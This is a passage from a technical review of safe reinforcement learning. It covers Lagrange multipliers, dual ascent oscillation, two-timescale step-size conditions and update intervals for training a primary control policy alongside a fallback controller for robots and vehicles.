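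The ablations suggest that early activation matters more than smoothness. On Ant, a smoothed version that began to penalise only at the full cost limit exceeded that limit in 52.9% of updates. When Yu and colleagues lowered its threshold to half the limit, this fell to 24.8%. The complete method, which also accounts for the current average cost, exceeded the limit in 6.7% of updates. Removing its quadratic smoothing term made the multiplier change about nine times as much per update, but the final cost stayed below the limit. On another robot, Swimmer, even the complete method exceeded the limit in 27.1% of updates.

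On HASARD, the method met the cost limit in all 18 settings and earned the highest reward of any method that did. Part of that lead may come from something other than the multiplier. On the easiest level of one task, the method earned 19.46, while unconstrained PPO earned 9.68. Better constraint enforcement doesn't usually double the return of an unconstrained learner. Yu and colleagues compared their own five runs with archived runs from the benchmark, so differences in implementation could have contributed.

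The theory covers only small problems in which the policy is stored in a table. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, τ = 1 and $\lambda_{\max}$ = 10, the formula in the proof requires a β smaller than $10^{-470}$ for convergence, while the experiments used 0.1. To reach the best policy exactly, β must also match the optimal multiplier, which is not known in advance. With any other β, the cost can settle away from the limit because the method keeps no running total that would remove a persistent error. In one HASARD setting, the cost settled at 12.8 with a limit of 50.

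The method is also hard to use for training a fallback because it handles one cumulative constraint, whereas the Oxford policies have several state-wise ones. It needs the total cost of each trajectory too, and if the two controllers take turns during a trajectory, that total does not show which of them caused the cost.

### One multiplier or one for every state

A cumulative constraint needs only one multiplier, whereas a state-wise constraint in theory needs one for every state. Suppose avoiding one unit of violation reduces reward by 1 unit in an open corridor and by 20 at a busy crossing. A shared multiplier of 5 is large enough to prevent violations in the corridor, but the policy will keep violating the constraint at the crossing.

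With clipped violations, a shared multiplier can still work if it is high enough for the state that needs the highest value. A value above 20 would make both places safe, and with exact optimisation it would not reduce performance in the corridor. In practice, random actions and model errors would make the policy extra cautious there. One multiplier per constraint is therefore a reasonable choice when safety reduces performance by a similar amount across states and every state in the batch has a safe action. The unicycle among stationary obstacles comes close to meeting these conditions if its starting positions are safe.

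When states differ widely, a neural network λ(x) can assign a multiplier to each. In 2021, *Feasible Actor-Critic* trained such a network by dual ascent, but the training oscillated. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weight updates that affect many states at once. For example, let λ(x) = wx be a network with a single weight, and suppose the state x = 3 has a violation of 1 and the state x = 1 has none. With a step size of 1, the multiplier at x = 3 should rise by 1 and the other should stay the same. But gradient ascent increases w by 3, which raises the multipliers by 9 and 3.

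The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network instead computes a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(x)+\mu F(x)\big),$$

and fits the network to these targets by least squares. F(x) is the discounted number of violations that the policy will cause from state x onwards. In the one-weight example, the best fit raises the multipliers by 0.9 and 0.3. The safe state still gets an undeserved increase, but the ninefold overshoot is gone.

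An implementation should hold the targets fixed while the network takes several gradient steps towards them. The first step points in the same direction as gradient ascent, and the two methods differ only in the later steps. The published loss function computes the target from the current network, so recomputing the target after each step would largely reproduce gradient ascent.

F can't be negative, so without a tolerance these multipliers could never fall either. To prevent overcautious policies, Zhang and colleagues relax the constraint to F(x) ≤ 0.1 in their experiments. With μ at its maximum of 5, the target for a safe state is 0.5 below the current multiplier. For a state with one certain and immediate violation, the target is 4.5 above the current multiplier, so multipliers still rise much faster than they fall.

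The group tested the method on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots that must avoid hazards or obey speed limits, with five training runs per task. The method had the best overall balance of return and cost of the methods compared. Single-multiplier dual ascent and the older multiplier network both oscillated strongly. When the group kept the augmented Lagrangian but trained the network by gradient ascent, oscillations increased and performance fell, which supports using the regression step.

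The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As a robot moved faster, the multipliers rose around an obstacle, because the robot needed more room to brake, and fell inside the obstacle, because the robot would leave it sooner. At high speed, the older network gave almost every position a similarly high multiplier.

The convergence proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy, that F is convex in it, and that the network can fit its targets exactly. Neural policies generally meet none of these conditions. All the tests were simulations with a single policy, so they do not show how well a multiplier network would work for a fallback. If the fallback is trained on few emergencies, the multiplier network could have to extrapolate in the states where its multipliers matter most.

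For a first version of a two-policy system, a separate multiplier for each constraint in each policy, with a tolerance and a capped penalty weight, is easier to check than a network that sets multipliers according to the state. A network is worth trying if violations persist in one kind of state while the policy is already too cautious in others.

### Recognising a badly set multiplier

An engineer who logs the multiplier, the constraint value, the return and the share of fallback steps can usually tell what is wrong. The same symptom can have several causes, so it is best to change one setting at a time.

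| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and multiplier rise and fall in turn, with the multiplier peaking late | The multiplier lags behind the policy | Add a proportional term or a moderate squared penalty; if the swings persist, reduce the step size |
| Cost stays above the limit and the multiplier barely moves | The step size is too small, or the constraint values are small compared with the reward | Increase the step size or rescale the constraint |
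| Multiplier stays high long after violations have stopped | Clipping prevents it from falling | Subtract a small tolerance in the update |
| Multiplier keeps rising and violations don't fall | The batch contains states with no safe action | Find these states, leave them out of the multiplier update, and cap the multiplier |
| Cost is far below the limit and the return is poor | The multiplier is too high, or the penalty starts too early | Lower the starting value or raise the threshold |
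| Policy becomes erratic late in training while violations are small | The penalty weight has grown too large | Cap the weight and raise it only while violations persist |
| Primary policy breaks the barrier condition to get closer to its goal | The Lyapunov term outweighs the barrier term | Rescale both conditions or give them separate penalty weights |
| Fallback breaks barrier conditions that the primary policy meets | The fallback's penalty weight has grown more slowly | Raise its growth factor to match its less frequent updates |
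| Policy is overcautious in easy states and unsafe in hard ones | One multiplier covers states with very different needs | Use separate multipliers for groups of states, or a multiplier network |
| Policy always chooses a rewarded fallback, or never does | A fixed reward for the fallback doesn't suit the policy's current skill | Tie the reward to the success rate, and restart from a policy that still attempts the task |

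## Why policies and multipliers are updated at different speeds

Dual ascent oscillates because a neural policy needs time to respond to each change in the multiplier. This delay does little harm if the policy learns much faster than the multiplier changes. Convergence proofs formalize this as conditions on the step sizes, and extend it to critics and learned estimates of which states are safe.

### An example with two numbers

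A simple example is minimising θ²/2 subject to θ ≥ 1, where θ stands for the policy's weights. The Lagrangian is θ²/2 + λ(1 − θ), and the solution is θ = 1 with λ = 1. For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian is minimised at θ = λ, so holding the multiplier at 0.4 would eventually produce θ = 0.4.

Let θ descend the Lagrangian at rate a while λ climbs it at rate b. In continuous time, and as long as λ is positive,

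$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-a(\theta-\lambda),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=b(1-\theta).$$

Deviations from the solution behave like $e^{st}$, where s solves

$$s^2+as+ab=0 .$$

When b > a/4, the roots are complex and the pair oscillates around the solution. With a = 0.1, the threshold is b = 0.025.

Suppose both variables start at zero and b = 0.1, with one unit of time corresponding to roughly one update. The multiplier rises until θ first reaches 1, at time 24. By then the multiplier is 1.30, so it pushes θ past the constraint to 1.16. Later θ falls to 0.97, which violates the constraint again. With b = 0.02, θ approaches 1 from below and never overshoots.

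| Multiplier rate b | Squared penalty weight c | Highest θ | Time until θ stays within 5% of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.16 | 53 |
| 0.02 | 0 | below 1 | 126 |
| 0.001 | 0 | below 1 | about 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | below 1 | 30 |

A slower multiplier gives a smoother approach, but θ violates the constraint throughout. The multiplier rises only while θ violates the constraint, and integrating its equation from 0 to 1 shows that the net violation over training is exactly 1/b, which is 10 for b = 0.1, 50 for b = 0.02 and 1,000 for b = 0.001. On a real machine, this is a strong reason to start the multiplier near its expected final value. Starting at 0.9 instead of 0 cuts the net violation by nine tenths.

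The last row adds a squared penalty, (c/2)(1 − θ)², which acts on both sides of θ = 1. This penalty moves the threshold for oscillation to a(1 + c)²/4. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.1, so the fast multiplier no longer oscillates, and θ also settles sooner than in any other row.

Real training takes discrete steps, which sets an upper limit on the multiplier's rate. If θ and λ update simultaneously without a squared penalty, oscillations die out only when b is below 1. At b = 1 they continue indefinitely, and above 1 they grow until the multiplier reaches zero.

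The ceiling matters for NLBAC, whose augmented Lagrangian uses the same number μ as the penalty weight and the multiplier's step size. If b = c = μ in the example, with one multiplier update per policy update, a larger μ damps θ more strongly but speeds up λ by just enough to cancel the benefit. At a = 0.1, the oscillations shrink by about 5% per update for every μ between 0.03 and 38, and beyond 38 the updates diverge. NLBAC also clips its violations, so these numbers do not carry over directly, but its multipliers should probably still update less often than its policies, especially as μ grows throughout training.

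### The step-size conditions

*Two-timescale stochastic approximation* is the theory of two coupled quantities that learn from noisy samples at different speeds. Let $\alpha_k$ be the step size of the fast quantity at update k and $\beta_k$ that of the slow one. The theory requires

$$\sum_k\alpha_k=\sum_k\beta_k=\infty,\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k^2<\infty,\quad \sum_k\beta_k^2<\infty,\qquad \frac{\beta_k}{\alpha_k}\to 0 .$$

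Because the step sizes sum to infinity, each quantity can move as far as necessary. If the step sizes were 1/k², which sum to about 1.64, a weight whose gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude could move at most about 1.64 from its starting value.

The noise dies out because the squares of the step sizes have finite sums. If a measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, tracking it with a constant step of 0.1 permanently leaves an error of about 0.23. Steps of 1/k produce a running average, whose error shrinks towards zero.

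As the ratio goes to zero, the fast quantity makes more and more progress in the time the slow one takes to move a given small distance. In the limit, the slow quantity is effectively constant while the fast one converges, so the fast one has already converged by the time the slow one moves appreciably. In the example, θ then follows λ so closely that the multiplier's equation becomes dλ/dt = b(1 − λ), which cannot oscillate because it has only one variable.

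Three speeds can use step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$, where $k$ is the update number. After a million updates, neighbouring step sizes differ by a factor of only about 16. Schedules of this form need exponents above 0.5 and no greater than 1. If all the step sizes start out equal, the slowest can therefore be at most 1,000 times smaller than the fastest after a million updates, and the step size of every additional component has to fit within that range.

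### Critics first and multipliers last

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use three speeds to train a single policy that should stay safe for ever. Let v(s) be positive where a state violates the constraint and zero or negative elsewhere. A safety critic learns the worst value that lies ahead under the current policy,

$$W(s)=\max\{v(s),\,W(s')\},$$

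where s′ is the next state. If W(s) ≤ 0, the policy never causes a violation from s. A neural network assigns each state its own multiplier, up to a cap.

The critics use the largest steps, so the proof can treat the policy as fixed while they learn. The Bellman update for reward and a discounted version of the update for W each multiply the error by at most γ, so the critics converge to that policy's true values.

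With exact critics and constant multipliers, the policy follows the noisy gradient of a fixed function, the Lagrangian. The noise averages out under the step-size conditions. Because the Lagrangian decreases along the policy's path, it serves as a Lyapunov function for the learning process, and the policy converges to a local minimum.

The multiplier network changes most slowly, so the policy has always adapted to the current multipliers. The multipliers converge to a local maximum of the Lagrangian. The policy and multipliers then form a local saddle point, where the policy is locally optimal for the constrained problem.

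The critics should update faster than the policy, which would otherwise exploit errors in their estimates before new data could correct them. The policy should in turn update faster than the multiplier, because a faster multiplier would jump between its cap and zero as the policy's violations started and stopped.

### Where an estimate of risk belongs

Irrecoverable states disturb this scheme because their violations never stop, so their multipliers climb to the cap. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a fourth learned component. Their method, RESPO, estimates for each state the probability p(s) of a future violation under the safest policy. The policy then minimises

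$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(-V(s)+\lambda V_c(s)\big)\big(1-p(s)\big)+V_c(s)\,p(s)\Big],$$

where V is the expected return and $V_c$ the expected discounted cost. Where p = 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian. Where p = 1, reward no longer counts and the policy only tries to keep the cost low, which can also bring the system back to a state where it can stay safe.

The multiplier rises in proportion to $V_c(s)(1-p(s))$. A state with an unavoidable cost of 1 therefore contributes 1 to the update if $p(s) = 0$, but only 0.01 if $p(s) = 0.99$. This gradually removes irrecoverable states from the multiplier's update without anyone identifying them by hand.

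RESPO updates the critics fastest, then the policy, then the risk estimate, and the multiplier slowest. The risk estimate has to change more slowly than the policy because it should describe the safest policy but can learn only from the current one. Early in training, a car that has not learned to brake will crash into an obstacle 60 m away, even though it could stop in 40 m. A fast estimate would mark a crash from that state as unavoidable. If the policy learns faster than the estimate, it learns to brake before the estimate has changed much, and the estimate then converges to the risk that remains.

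The estimate must also update faster than the multiplier. Otherwise, unavoidable violations would keep counting in full, and the multiplier could grow so large that reward hardly influenced the policy.

Ganai and colleagues tested this order by changing only the estimate's learning rate. It starts at 0.0001, between 0.0003 for the policy and 0.00005 for the multiplier. A tenfold increase makes the estimate faster than the policy, and a tenfold decrease makes it slower than the multiplier. Either change roughly halved the reward, while violations generally stayed the same. A hundredfold change in either direction reduced the reward almost to zero, and violations generally decreased. The wrong order thus made the policy overcautious. None of the alternative rates lay between those of the policy and the multiplier, so the experiment supports the order but does not show how far apart the speeds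 need to be.

The proof also relies on a very large multiplier to make the current policy resemble the safest one. With rewards of at most 1, costs of 0 or 1, γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the paper's formula for a sufficient multiplier gives at least 2.3 million. A much smaller value may work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Why a learned certificate comes last

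Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, learn a safety certificate along with the policy but update it more slowly than the multipliers. Their certificate is a *safety index* φ, which is low in safe states and high in dangerous ones, the opposite of a barrier function. Every action must satisfy

$$\phi(s')<\max\{\phi(s)-\eta_D,\,0\},$$

with $\eta_D$ a fixed amount. A positive index has to fall by more than this amount or drop below zero, and an index at or below zero has to end up below zero.

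For obstacle avoidance, the group uses

$$\phi=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\dot d,$$

where d is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the smallest permitted distance and $\dot d$ the rate at which the distance changes. Training adjusts σ, n and k until a permitted action exists in every state that the system visits. The loss for these three numbers is the average violation of the condition under the best policy for the current index.

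The braking car shows why the certificate has to be updated more slowly than the policy. With n = 1 and σ and $d_{\min}$ set to zero, the index is −d + kv, where v is the closing speed. Braking at 5 m/s² changes the index by v − 5k per second, so at 20 m/s the brakes can stop it from rising only if k is at least 4. With a half-trained policy that brakes at 2.5 m/s², k would seem to need to be at least 8. The index would then classify the car as unsafe from 160 m away instead of 80 m, because of a weakness that further training would soon have fixed.

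The certificate also depends on the multipliers. At the optimum, the product of the multiplier and the constraint value is zero in every state with a permitted action. In a state with no permitted action, the multiplier rises to its cap $\lambda_{\max}$. The converged multipliers therefore show which states a better certificate has to fix. Ma and colleagues show that the Lagrangian then equals $\lambda_{\max}$ times the certificate's loss, plus a constant. The policy, multipliers and certificate can therefore all be trained on the Lagrangian, with the certificate updated in the outer loop.

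RESPO's risk estimate has a different place in the order of update speeds because the multiplier depends on it to determine which violations to count. In the joint method, the certificate instead depends on the multipliers, which indicate where no permitted action exists.

On the Safety Gym tasks in the main comparison, the joint method was the only one that learned a policy without violations in every environment, although it gave up some reward on goal-reaching tasks. Its convergence proof assumes that the critics are already fully trained, on the grounds that a bounded error in them would not prevent convergence. However, such an error can still change where training converges. In the θ² example, if the violation used to update the multiplier is always 0.1 smaller than the true one, training settles at θ = 0.9 and violates the constraint permanently.

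### What the theorems leave out

The published experiments do not follow the step-size conditions closely. Their starting and final learning rates were as follows.

| Component | Reachability Constrained RL, quadrotor | Reachability Constrained RL, Safety Gym | RESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 0.0001 → 0.000001 | 0.0003 → 0 | 0.001 → 0 |
| Policy | 0.00002 → 0.000001 | 0.0003 → 0 | 0.0003 → 0 |
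| Risk estimate | – | – | 0.0001 → 0 |
| Multiplier | 0.0000006 → 0.0000001 | 0.0001 → 0 | 0.00005 → 0 |

In the quadrotor task, the critics' learning rate starts at five times the policy's and ends equal to it, although the theorem requires the gap to widen. Updating the policy and multiplier less often keeps some difference in speed. In the Safety Gym experiments, the critics and the policy have the same learning rate from the start. RESPO keeps its rates in a constant ratio of 20 : 6 : 2 : 1.

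Yu and colleagues acknowledge that no finite training run can satisfy the condition of infinite total steps. Adam, the optimiser in both papers, moves each weight by at most about one learning rate per update. The quadrotor's multiplier learning rate averages 0.00000035, so a million updates can move a weight by no more than about 0.35. Training may therefore end before the multiplier network reaches the value the theory predicts.

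The theorems for Reachability Constrained RL and RESPO also assume finitely many states and actions, while the experiments use continuous ones. All three proofs require limits on how abruptly the networks' outputs or gradients can change. Yu and colleagues note that ensuring such limits is still an open problem for neural networks in general. They clip gradients as a practical substitute for the projection in the proof.

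Discounting creates another gap between proof and promise. The safety critic converges because its update is discounted:

$$W(s)=(1-\gamma)\,v(s)+\gamma\max\{v(s),W(s')\}.$$

Suppose v is −1 in every state up to a crash and 1 from then on. If the crash is certain to happen in n steps, the formula gives W = −1 + 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, this is negative for every n above 68, so the critic rates a state as safe even if a crash 69 steps later is certain. With steps of 0.1 s, a car that needs four seconds to brake takes 40 steps, well within this limit. With steps of 0.02 s, the same manoeuvre takes 200 steps, so the critic would rate some states as safe when it is already too late to brake. An engineer should therefore choose γ to suit the time the system needs to stop or recover.

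Convergence to a local optimum is also a weak guarantee. A vehicle waiting behind an obstacle may be at a local optimum if every small change to its policy either causes a collision or gains nothing. The proofs also assume that the local optimum moves smoothly as the multiplier changes, which can be false even if the policy has unlimited time to adapt.

The dual ascent example is such a case. Its fast and slow policies have costs of 5 and 1, and the limit is 2. Shrinking steps make the multiplier converge to 5, where the two policies tie, but the policy keeps switching between them and the last one may still exceed the limit. Convergence of the average is therefore not enough for an engineer who deploys the last network. That engineer needs *last-iterate convergence*, in which the final policy itself approaches the solution.

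Randomising between the two policies does not solve the problem by itself. A policy that chooses the fast option with probability q has an expected cost of 1 + 4q, and at λ = 5 its penalised return is 85 for every q. Adding a squared penalty on the difference between the cost and the limit makes the penalised return highest at q = 1/4, where the cost equals the limit. In this example, updating the policy and the multiplier at different speeds could not select that policy.

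The theorems also do not restrict what the policy does before it reaches the optimum. Yu and colleagues state that their method aims for safety after convergence. It commits more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe region. Ganai and colleagues leave preventing violations during training to future work on RESPO, and their 2024 survey of reachability methods still lists safety during training among the open challenges.

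### Adding a second policy

All three methods train only one policy, so none of the three proofs covers a fallback controller. Yu and colleagues contrast their single policy with methods that switch between a task policy and a safe one.

Extending the argument to NLBAC would require placing the fallback in the order. The fallback maximises the primary policy's value function, which keeps changing while the primary policy learns. The natural order is therefore the critics, the primary policy, its multipliers, the fallback and the fallback's multipliers. Once the primary policy and its multipliers have settled, the fallback has a fixed objective, and the same kind of proof could in principle apply to it.

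That order conflicts with a main purpose of a fallback, which is to protect the system while the primary policy is still learning. The fallback can be trained first if its objective does not depend on the primary policy. PS2-RL's backup meets this condition because it only has to reach a certified region safely.

The training data present a harder problem, because the critics can converge only if the data keep covering the states and actions that matter to the policy being trained. If NLBAC's buffer leaves out the fallback's transitions, no difference in update speeds can make up for the missing data. Storing those transitions helps only once the buffer has collected enough of them.

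The fallback also affects the data the primary policy trains on. Updating the fallback slowly keeps this effect nearly constant over short periods, which is the practical reason to update it at its own speed, but this does not prove that the two policies converge together. Eisele and colleagues freeze one policy while training the other, so the frozen policy's effect stays constant within each round.

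## Choosing how often to update each part

In the convergence theorems, the parts of an algorithm learn at different speeds because they have different step sizes. An engineer can also slow a part down by updating it less often. With an *update interval* of k, the algorithm updates that part at every k-th training step. NLBAC has three update intervals, one each for the dynamics model, the multipliers and the fallback controller.

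### Intervals in two earlier algorithms

*Feasible Actor-Critic* introduced separate update intervals for its policy and multiplier network because alternating gradient updates converged poorly. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other, and from an actor-critic method that updates the policy less often than the critics. The table below lists the paper's settings, and its last column shows each learning rate divided by the update interval for the speed-limit tasks, in millionths.

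| Component | Interval, walking robots with a speed limit | Interval, robots avoiding obstacles | Learning rate, start → end | Rate per gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 → 0.000001 | 80 → 1 |
| Policy | 2 | 4 | 0.00003 → 0.000001 | 15 → 0.5 |
| Multiplier network | 6 | 12 | 0.00005 → 0.000005 | 8.3 → 0.83 |

In both groups of tasks, the multiplier network gets one update for every three policy updates. Its learning rate is higher than the policy's, so it starts out slower only because it is updated less often. Its speed relative to the policy's rises from 56% at the start of training to 167% at the end. If all the rates fall linearly over the same period, it overtakes the policy in about the last 5% of training. This may do little harm because the rates are so small by then, but anyone copying the settings could avoid it by lowering the multiplier's final learning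 rate to 0.000001.

The method also delays training the multiplier network until the estimated cost approaches its limit. According to the paper, the update intervals and this delay significantly improved stability, but oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier updates remain unsolved.

Delaying the multiplier updates would probably help NLBAC even more, because its multipliers can only rise. An untrained policy and an inaccurate model produce large violations in the first few thousand steps, and these would raise the multipliers permanently. The squared penalty still discourages violations while the multipliers are fixed.

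*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two intervals in its algorithm, Safe Set Actor-Critic. The constraint comes from a safety index that the engineer designs in advance. An additional critic, updated at every gradient step, learns how each action changes the index. Ma and colleagues describe delayed updates as a practical way to implement the step-size assumption in their convergence proof. They write in the text that the multiplier's learning rate should be much smaller than the policy's, but the printed formula reverses the two, so an engineer should follow the text.

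### One pass of NLBAC's loop

NLBAC adds a dynamics model and a second policy to this scheme. Suppose the loop updates the model every 10 steps, the multipliers every 4 and the fallback every 5. At step 20 every part is due for an update, and the loop runs as follows.

1. The dynamics model trains on recorded sequences of states, because 20 is a multiple of 10.
2. The critics and the Lyapunov network train on a batch from the replay buffer. This happens at every step, with a higher learning rate than the policies have.
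3. The model predicts where the primary policy's actions would lead, and the primary policy takes one gradient step on its augmented Lagrangian. This also happens at every step.
4. The primary policy's multipliers rise by the penalty weight times the violation in the batch, because 20 is a multiple of 4.
5. The primary policy's penalty weight grows by a fixed factor, as it does at every step.
6. The fallback takes a gradient step on its own augmented Lagrangian, because 20 is a multiple of 5. Its multipliers rise too, because 20 is a multiple of 4 × 5. Its penalty weight then grows by the same factor as the primary policy's.
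7. The takeover rule selects a controller, which acts for one time step. The buffer stores the transition if the primary policy acted.

At step 21, only items 2, 3, 5 and 7 take place.

The 2025 pseudocode starts at step 0, when every update is due but the buffer is still empty, so an implementation has to collect some data before it starts training. The loop also continues to train while the fallback is in control. In a 50-step intervention, the primary policy gets 50 updates without any new data, and the fallback's weights change ten times during its manoeuvre. Failures would be easier to trace if the fallback's weights stayed fixed until it handed back control, with the missed updates made up afterwards.

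Intervals from different papers are not directly comparable. NLBAC's loop makes one pass per action, so its intervals count both actions and training steps. *Feasible Actor-Critic* counts gradient steps, which its code runs separately from data collection. It also skips the policy update on some steps, while NLBAC updates its primary policy on every step. NLBAC would therefore need a multiplier interval of 3 to match *Feasible Actor-Critic*'s ratio of three policy updates per multiplier update.

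### What the schedule does to the fallback's caution

The next table shows the same schedule over 1,000 steps. The penalty weights start at 1 and are multiplied by 1.001 each time they are updated. The last row assumes that the multipliers start at zero and that every batch has a total violation of 0.1.

| After 1,000 steps | Primary policy | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | 1,000 | 200 |
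| Multiplier updates | 250 | 50 |
| Growth of the penalty weight | 2.72-fold | 1.22-fold |
| Value of a multiplier | 43 | 5.5 |

Each policy gets four updates per multiplier update, so both have the same number of updates to respond to a multiplier change. To keep this ratio, the code updates the fallback's multipliers at an interval equal to the product of the fallback's update interval and the multiplier interval. If it checked only for multiples of the multiplier interval, the ratio could change. For example, with both intervals set to 4, the fallback's multipliers would rise at every fallback update.

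The fallback follows the primary policy's schedule at one-fifth the speed. If both policies kept violating the barrier condition by the same amount, the primary policy's multiplier would reach 43 after 1,000 steps and the fallback's after 5,000. Until then, the fallback's training would penalise violations less. If a shortcut past an obstacle raised the objective by 20 for each unit of violation, then after 1,000 steps training would steer the primary policy away from the shortcut but still push the fallback towards it.

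This comparison may overstate the problem. The fallback has no Lyapunov condition pulling it towards the goal, so it may need a smaller multiplier. Its multiplier also rises faster if its violations are larger. Even so, a schedule that makes the fallback less cautious than the policy is a poor default.

Raising the fallback's growth factor to 1.001⁵, or about 1.005, makes the two penalty weights grow equally fast. In the example, however, the fallback's multiplier still reaches only 8.5, because it gets a fifth as many updates. Updating the multiplier every time the fallback is updated would raise it to 34, but the fallback would then have only one update to respond to each change. It is probably better to match the growth rates and start the fallback's barrier multipliers at the values the primary policy's multipliers reached in a trial run. Both policies have the same barrier conditions,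 in the same units, so these values should be roughly the right size.

### When an interval acts like a smaller step

Updating a part every k steps is roughly equivalent to updating it at every step with 1/k of the step size, if its gradient changes little between updates. In the earlier example with θ and λ, the policy weight θ moves a tenth of the way towards λ at each step. Updating λ every fifth step with a step size of 0.1 eventually shrinks the remaining error by 2.67% per step. Updating it at every step with a step size of 0.02 shrinks the error by 2.65% per step, and neither schedule causes oscillation.

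The equivalence no longer holds when individual updates are large. A step size of 2.5 at every 125th step has the same average of 0.02 per step. But θ settles almost completely between updates, so each update multiplies the error in λ by about −1.5. An initial error of 0.1 becomes −0.15, then 0.225, and keeps growing in magnitude. Waiting longer between updates doesn't help, because each update is too big.

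A squared penalty changes this result. In NLBAC, the penalty weight μ is also the multiplier's step size. If θ settles fully between multiplier updates, each update divides the error in λ by 1 + μ, so a larger μ speeds up convergence. But the policy's own gradient steps diverge in this example once μ exceeds 19. When both parts update at every step, first θ and then λ, the limit is about 12.7. The earlier limit of 38 applies when they update simultaneously. Updating the multiplier less often therefore raises the limit on μ somewhat but doesn't remove it.

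Four small updates give the same average speed as one update four times as large, but they use four batches, so their combined noise is half as large. The single update needs a quarter of the computation. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses the Adam optimiser, which averages gradients over roughly the last ten updates. At a multiplier interval of 12, those updates cover 120 gradient steps, during which the policy changes 30 times, so each multiplier update is partly based on older policies.

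Another reason to use an interval between multiplier updates in NLBAC is that lengthening it slows the multipliers without changing the policy's objective, whereas reducing μ would also weaken the squared penalty.

The convergence theorem requires the ratio of the slow part's speed to the fast part's to approach zero, and a constant interval does not meet this condition. With an interval of 4 and equal step sizes, the ratio stays at one quarter however long training lasts. An interval that kept doubling would bring the ratio towards zero, but the step sizes would also have to shrink to remove the noise.

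NLBAC's growing penalty coefficient, μ, shifts the relative update speeds in the opposite direction. With a growth factor of 1.001, μ quadruples in about 1,390 steps. At that point, updating the multipliers every four steps has as much effect as updating them every step did at the start. If the policy's learning rate stays constant, the multipliers keep speeding up relative to the policy until μ stops growing.

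### A fallback that lags behind the critic

The fallback trains on the primary policy's critic, but the primary policy's training objective does not depend on the fallback. Updating the fallback too often or too rarely therefore cannot directly destabilise the critic or the primary policy. It can still affect them indirectly, because the fallback determines where the vehicle is when the primary policy takes over again.

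When the critic changes, the fallback needs more updates to adjust. Suppose the primary policy has only ever found a way round an obstacle on the right, and then learns a better route on the left. The critic's estimates soon favour moving left, but a fallback that has had few updates since then will still steer right, possibly to a place from which the new primary policy drives back into danger.

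The fallback is usually further behind than its interval suggests, because each update corrects only part of its error. Let the best fallback action change by v per step, and let each update close a fraction a of the gap. Just before an update, the gap settles at

$$\frac{k\,v}{a},$$

where k is the fallback's interval. The following table uses v = 0.001 and a = 0.1, for a steering command between −1 and 1. Its last column shows what happens if the critic wrongly favours a different action for 20 steps.

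| Fallback interval | Fallback updates in 1,000 steps | Steering error from lag | Share of the way the fallback moves towards the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 88% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.5 | at most 10% |

At an interval of 50, the lag is a quarter of the steering range, while at an interval of 1 the fallback follows nearly every temporary error in the critic. An intermediate interval limits both problems, but the right value depends on how fast the critic is changing. The critic changes quickly early in training, when the untrained primary policy probably needs the fallback most often. Starting with a short interval and lengthening it later may therefore work better than keeping it constant.

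The same lag affects safety. When the model learns that a sharp turn swings the vehicle wider than predicted, the primary policy can begin to adapt at the next step, but the fallback adapts only at its own updates and may have to take over before it has finished adapting.

A longer interval saves computation. At an interval of 5, the two policies need 1,200 updates per 1,000 steps instead of 2,000. Published running times suggest that training a fallback does not take prohibitively long. Zhao and colleagues trained the unicycle for 200 episodes in 2 hours 3 minutes with a fallback, and in 2 hours 58 minutes with a learned certificate and no fallback. The simulated quadcopter took 2 hours 52 minutes with the fallback and 2 hours 16 minutes without it. These times do not show how much time the fallback alone adds, because training the certificate also takes time.

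### What the published experiments tested

Zhao and colleagues adopted delayed updates from *Feasible Actor-Critic* in the 2024 version of NLBAC and kept all three intervals in 2025. Neither paper gives values for the intervals, the learning rates or the growth factor, so anyone reproducing the results has to take these settings from the released code.

The 2025 ablation study varied the step size of the multiplier updates but not the update intervals. It compared the augmented Lagrangian with dual ascent, using five fixed learning rates for the unicycle, a linearly decaying rate for car-following and an exponentially decaying one for the quadcopter. Each curve averages fifteen training runs. All other settings stayed the same, so both methods updated the multipliers at the same interval, which may have suited one method better than the other.

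*Feasible Actor-Critic* reports one pair of intervals for each group of tasks and does not compare it with alternatives. The closest evidence is Ganai and colleagues' learning-rate test of RESPO, which supports having the parts learn in the right order of speed but doesn't establish whether an interval should be 3 or 30. An engineer has to determine the interval for each task.

### A tuning order

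It makes sense to tune each part after the parts it depends on, starting with the critics and the model. The critics should update at every step. The model can also update at every step at first, and the engineer can lengthen this interval as long as the model's error on new transitions, measured before it trains on them, stays well below the effect of a typical action.

Sampling from the buffer can delay the model's learning from new data more than the interval between updates does. *Feasible Actor-Critic* uses a batch size of 256 and a buffer of 500,000 transitions, so each transition in a full buffer appears in one batch out of 1,953 on average. If the model is updated every 10 time steps of 0.02 s, that is about once every six and a half minutes of driving. Reserving part of each batch for recent transitions would reduce this delay more than shortening the interval from 10 steps to 5.

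The engineer next sets the update interval for the primary policy's multipliers, using a simulator with the fallback switched off. An interval of 3 or 4 is a reasonable starting point. The engineer should lengthen it if the multipliers keep rising after violations begin to fall, and shorten it if violations persist even though the policy has stopped changing between multiplier updates.

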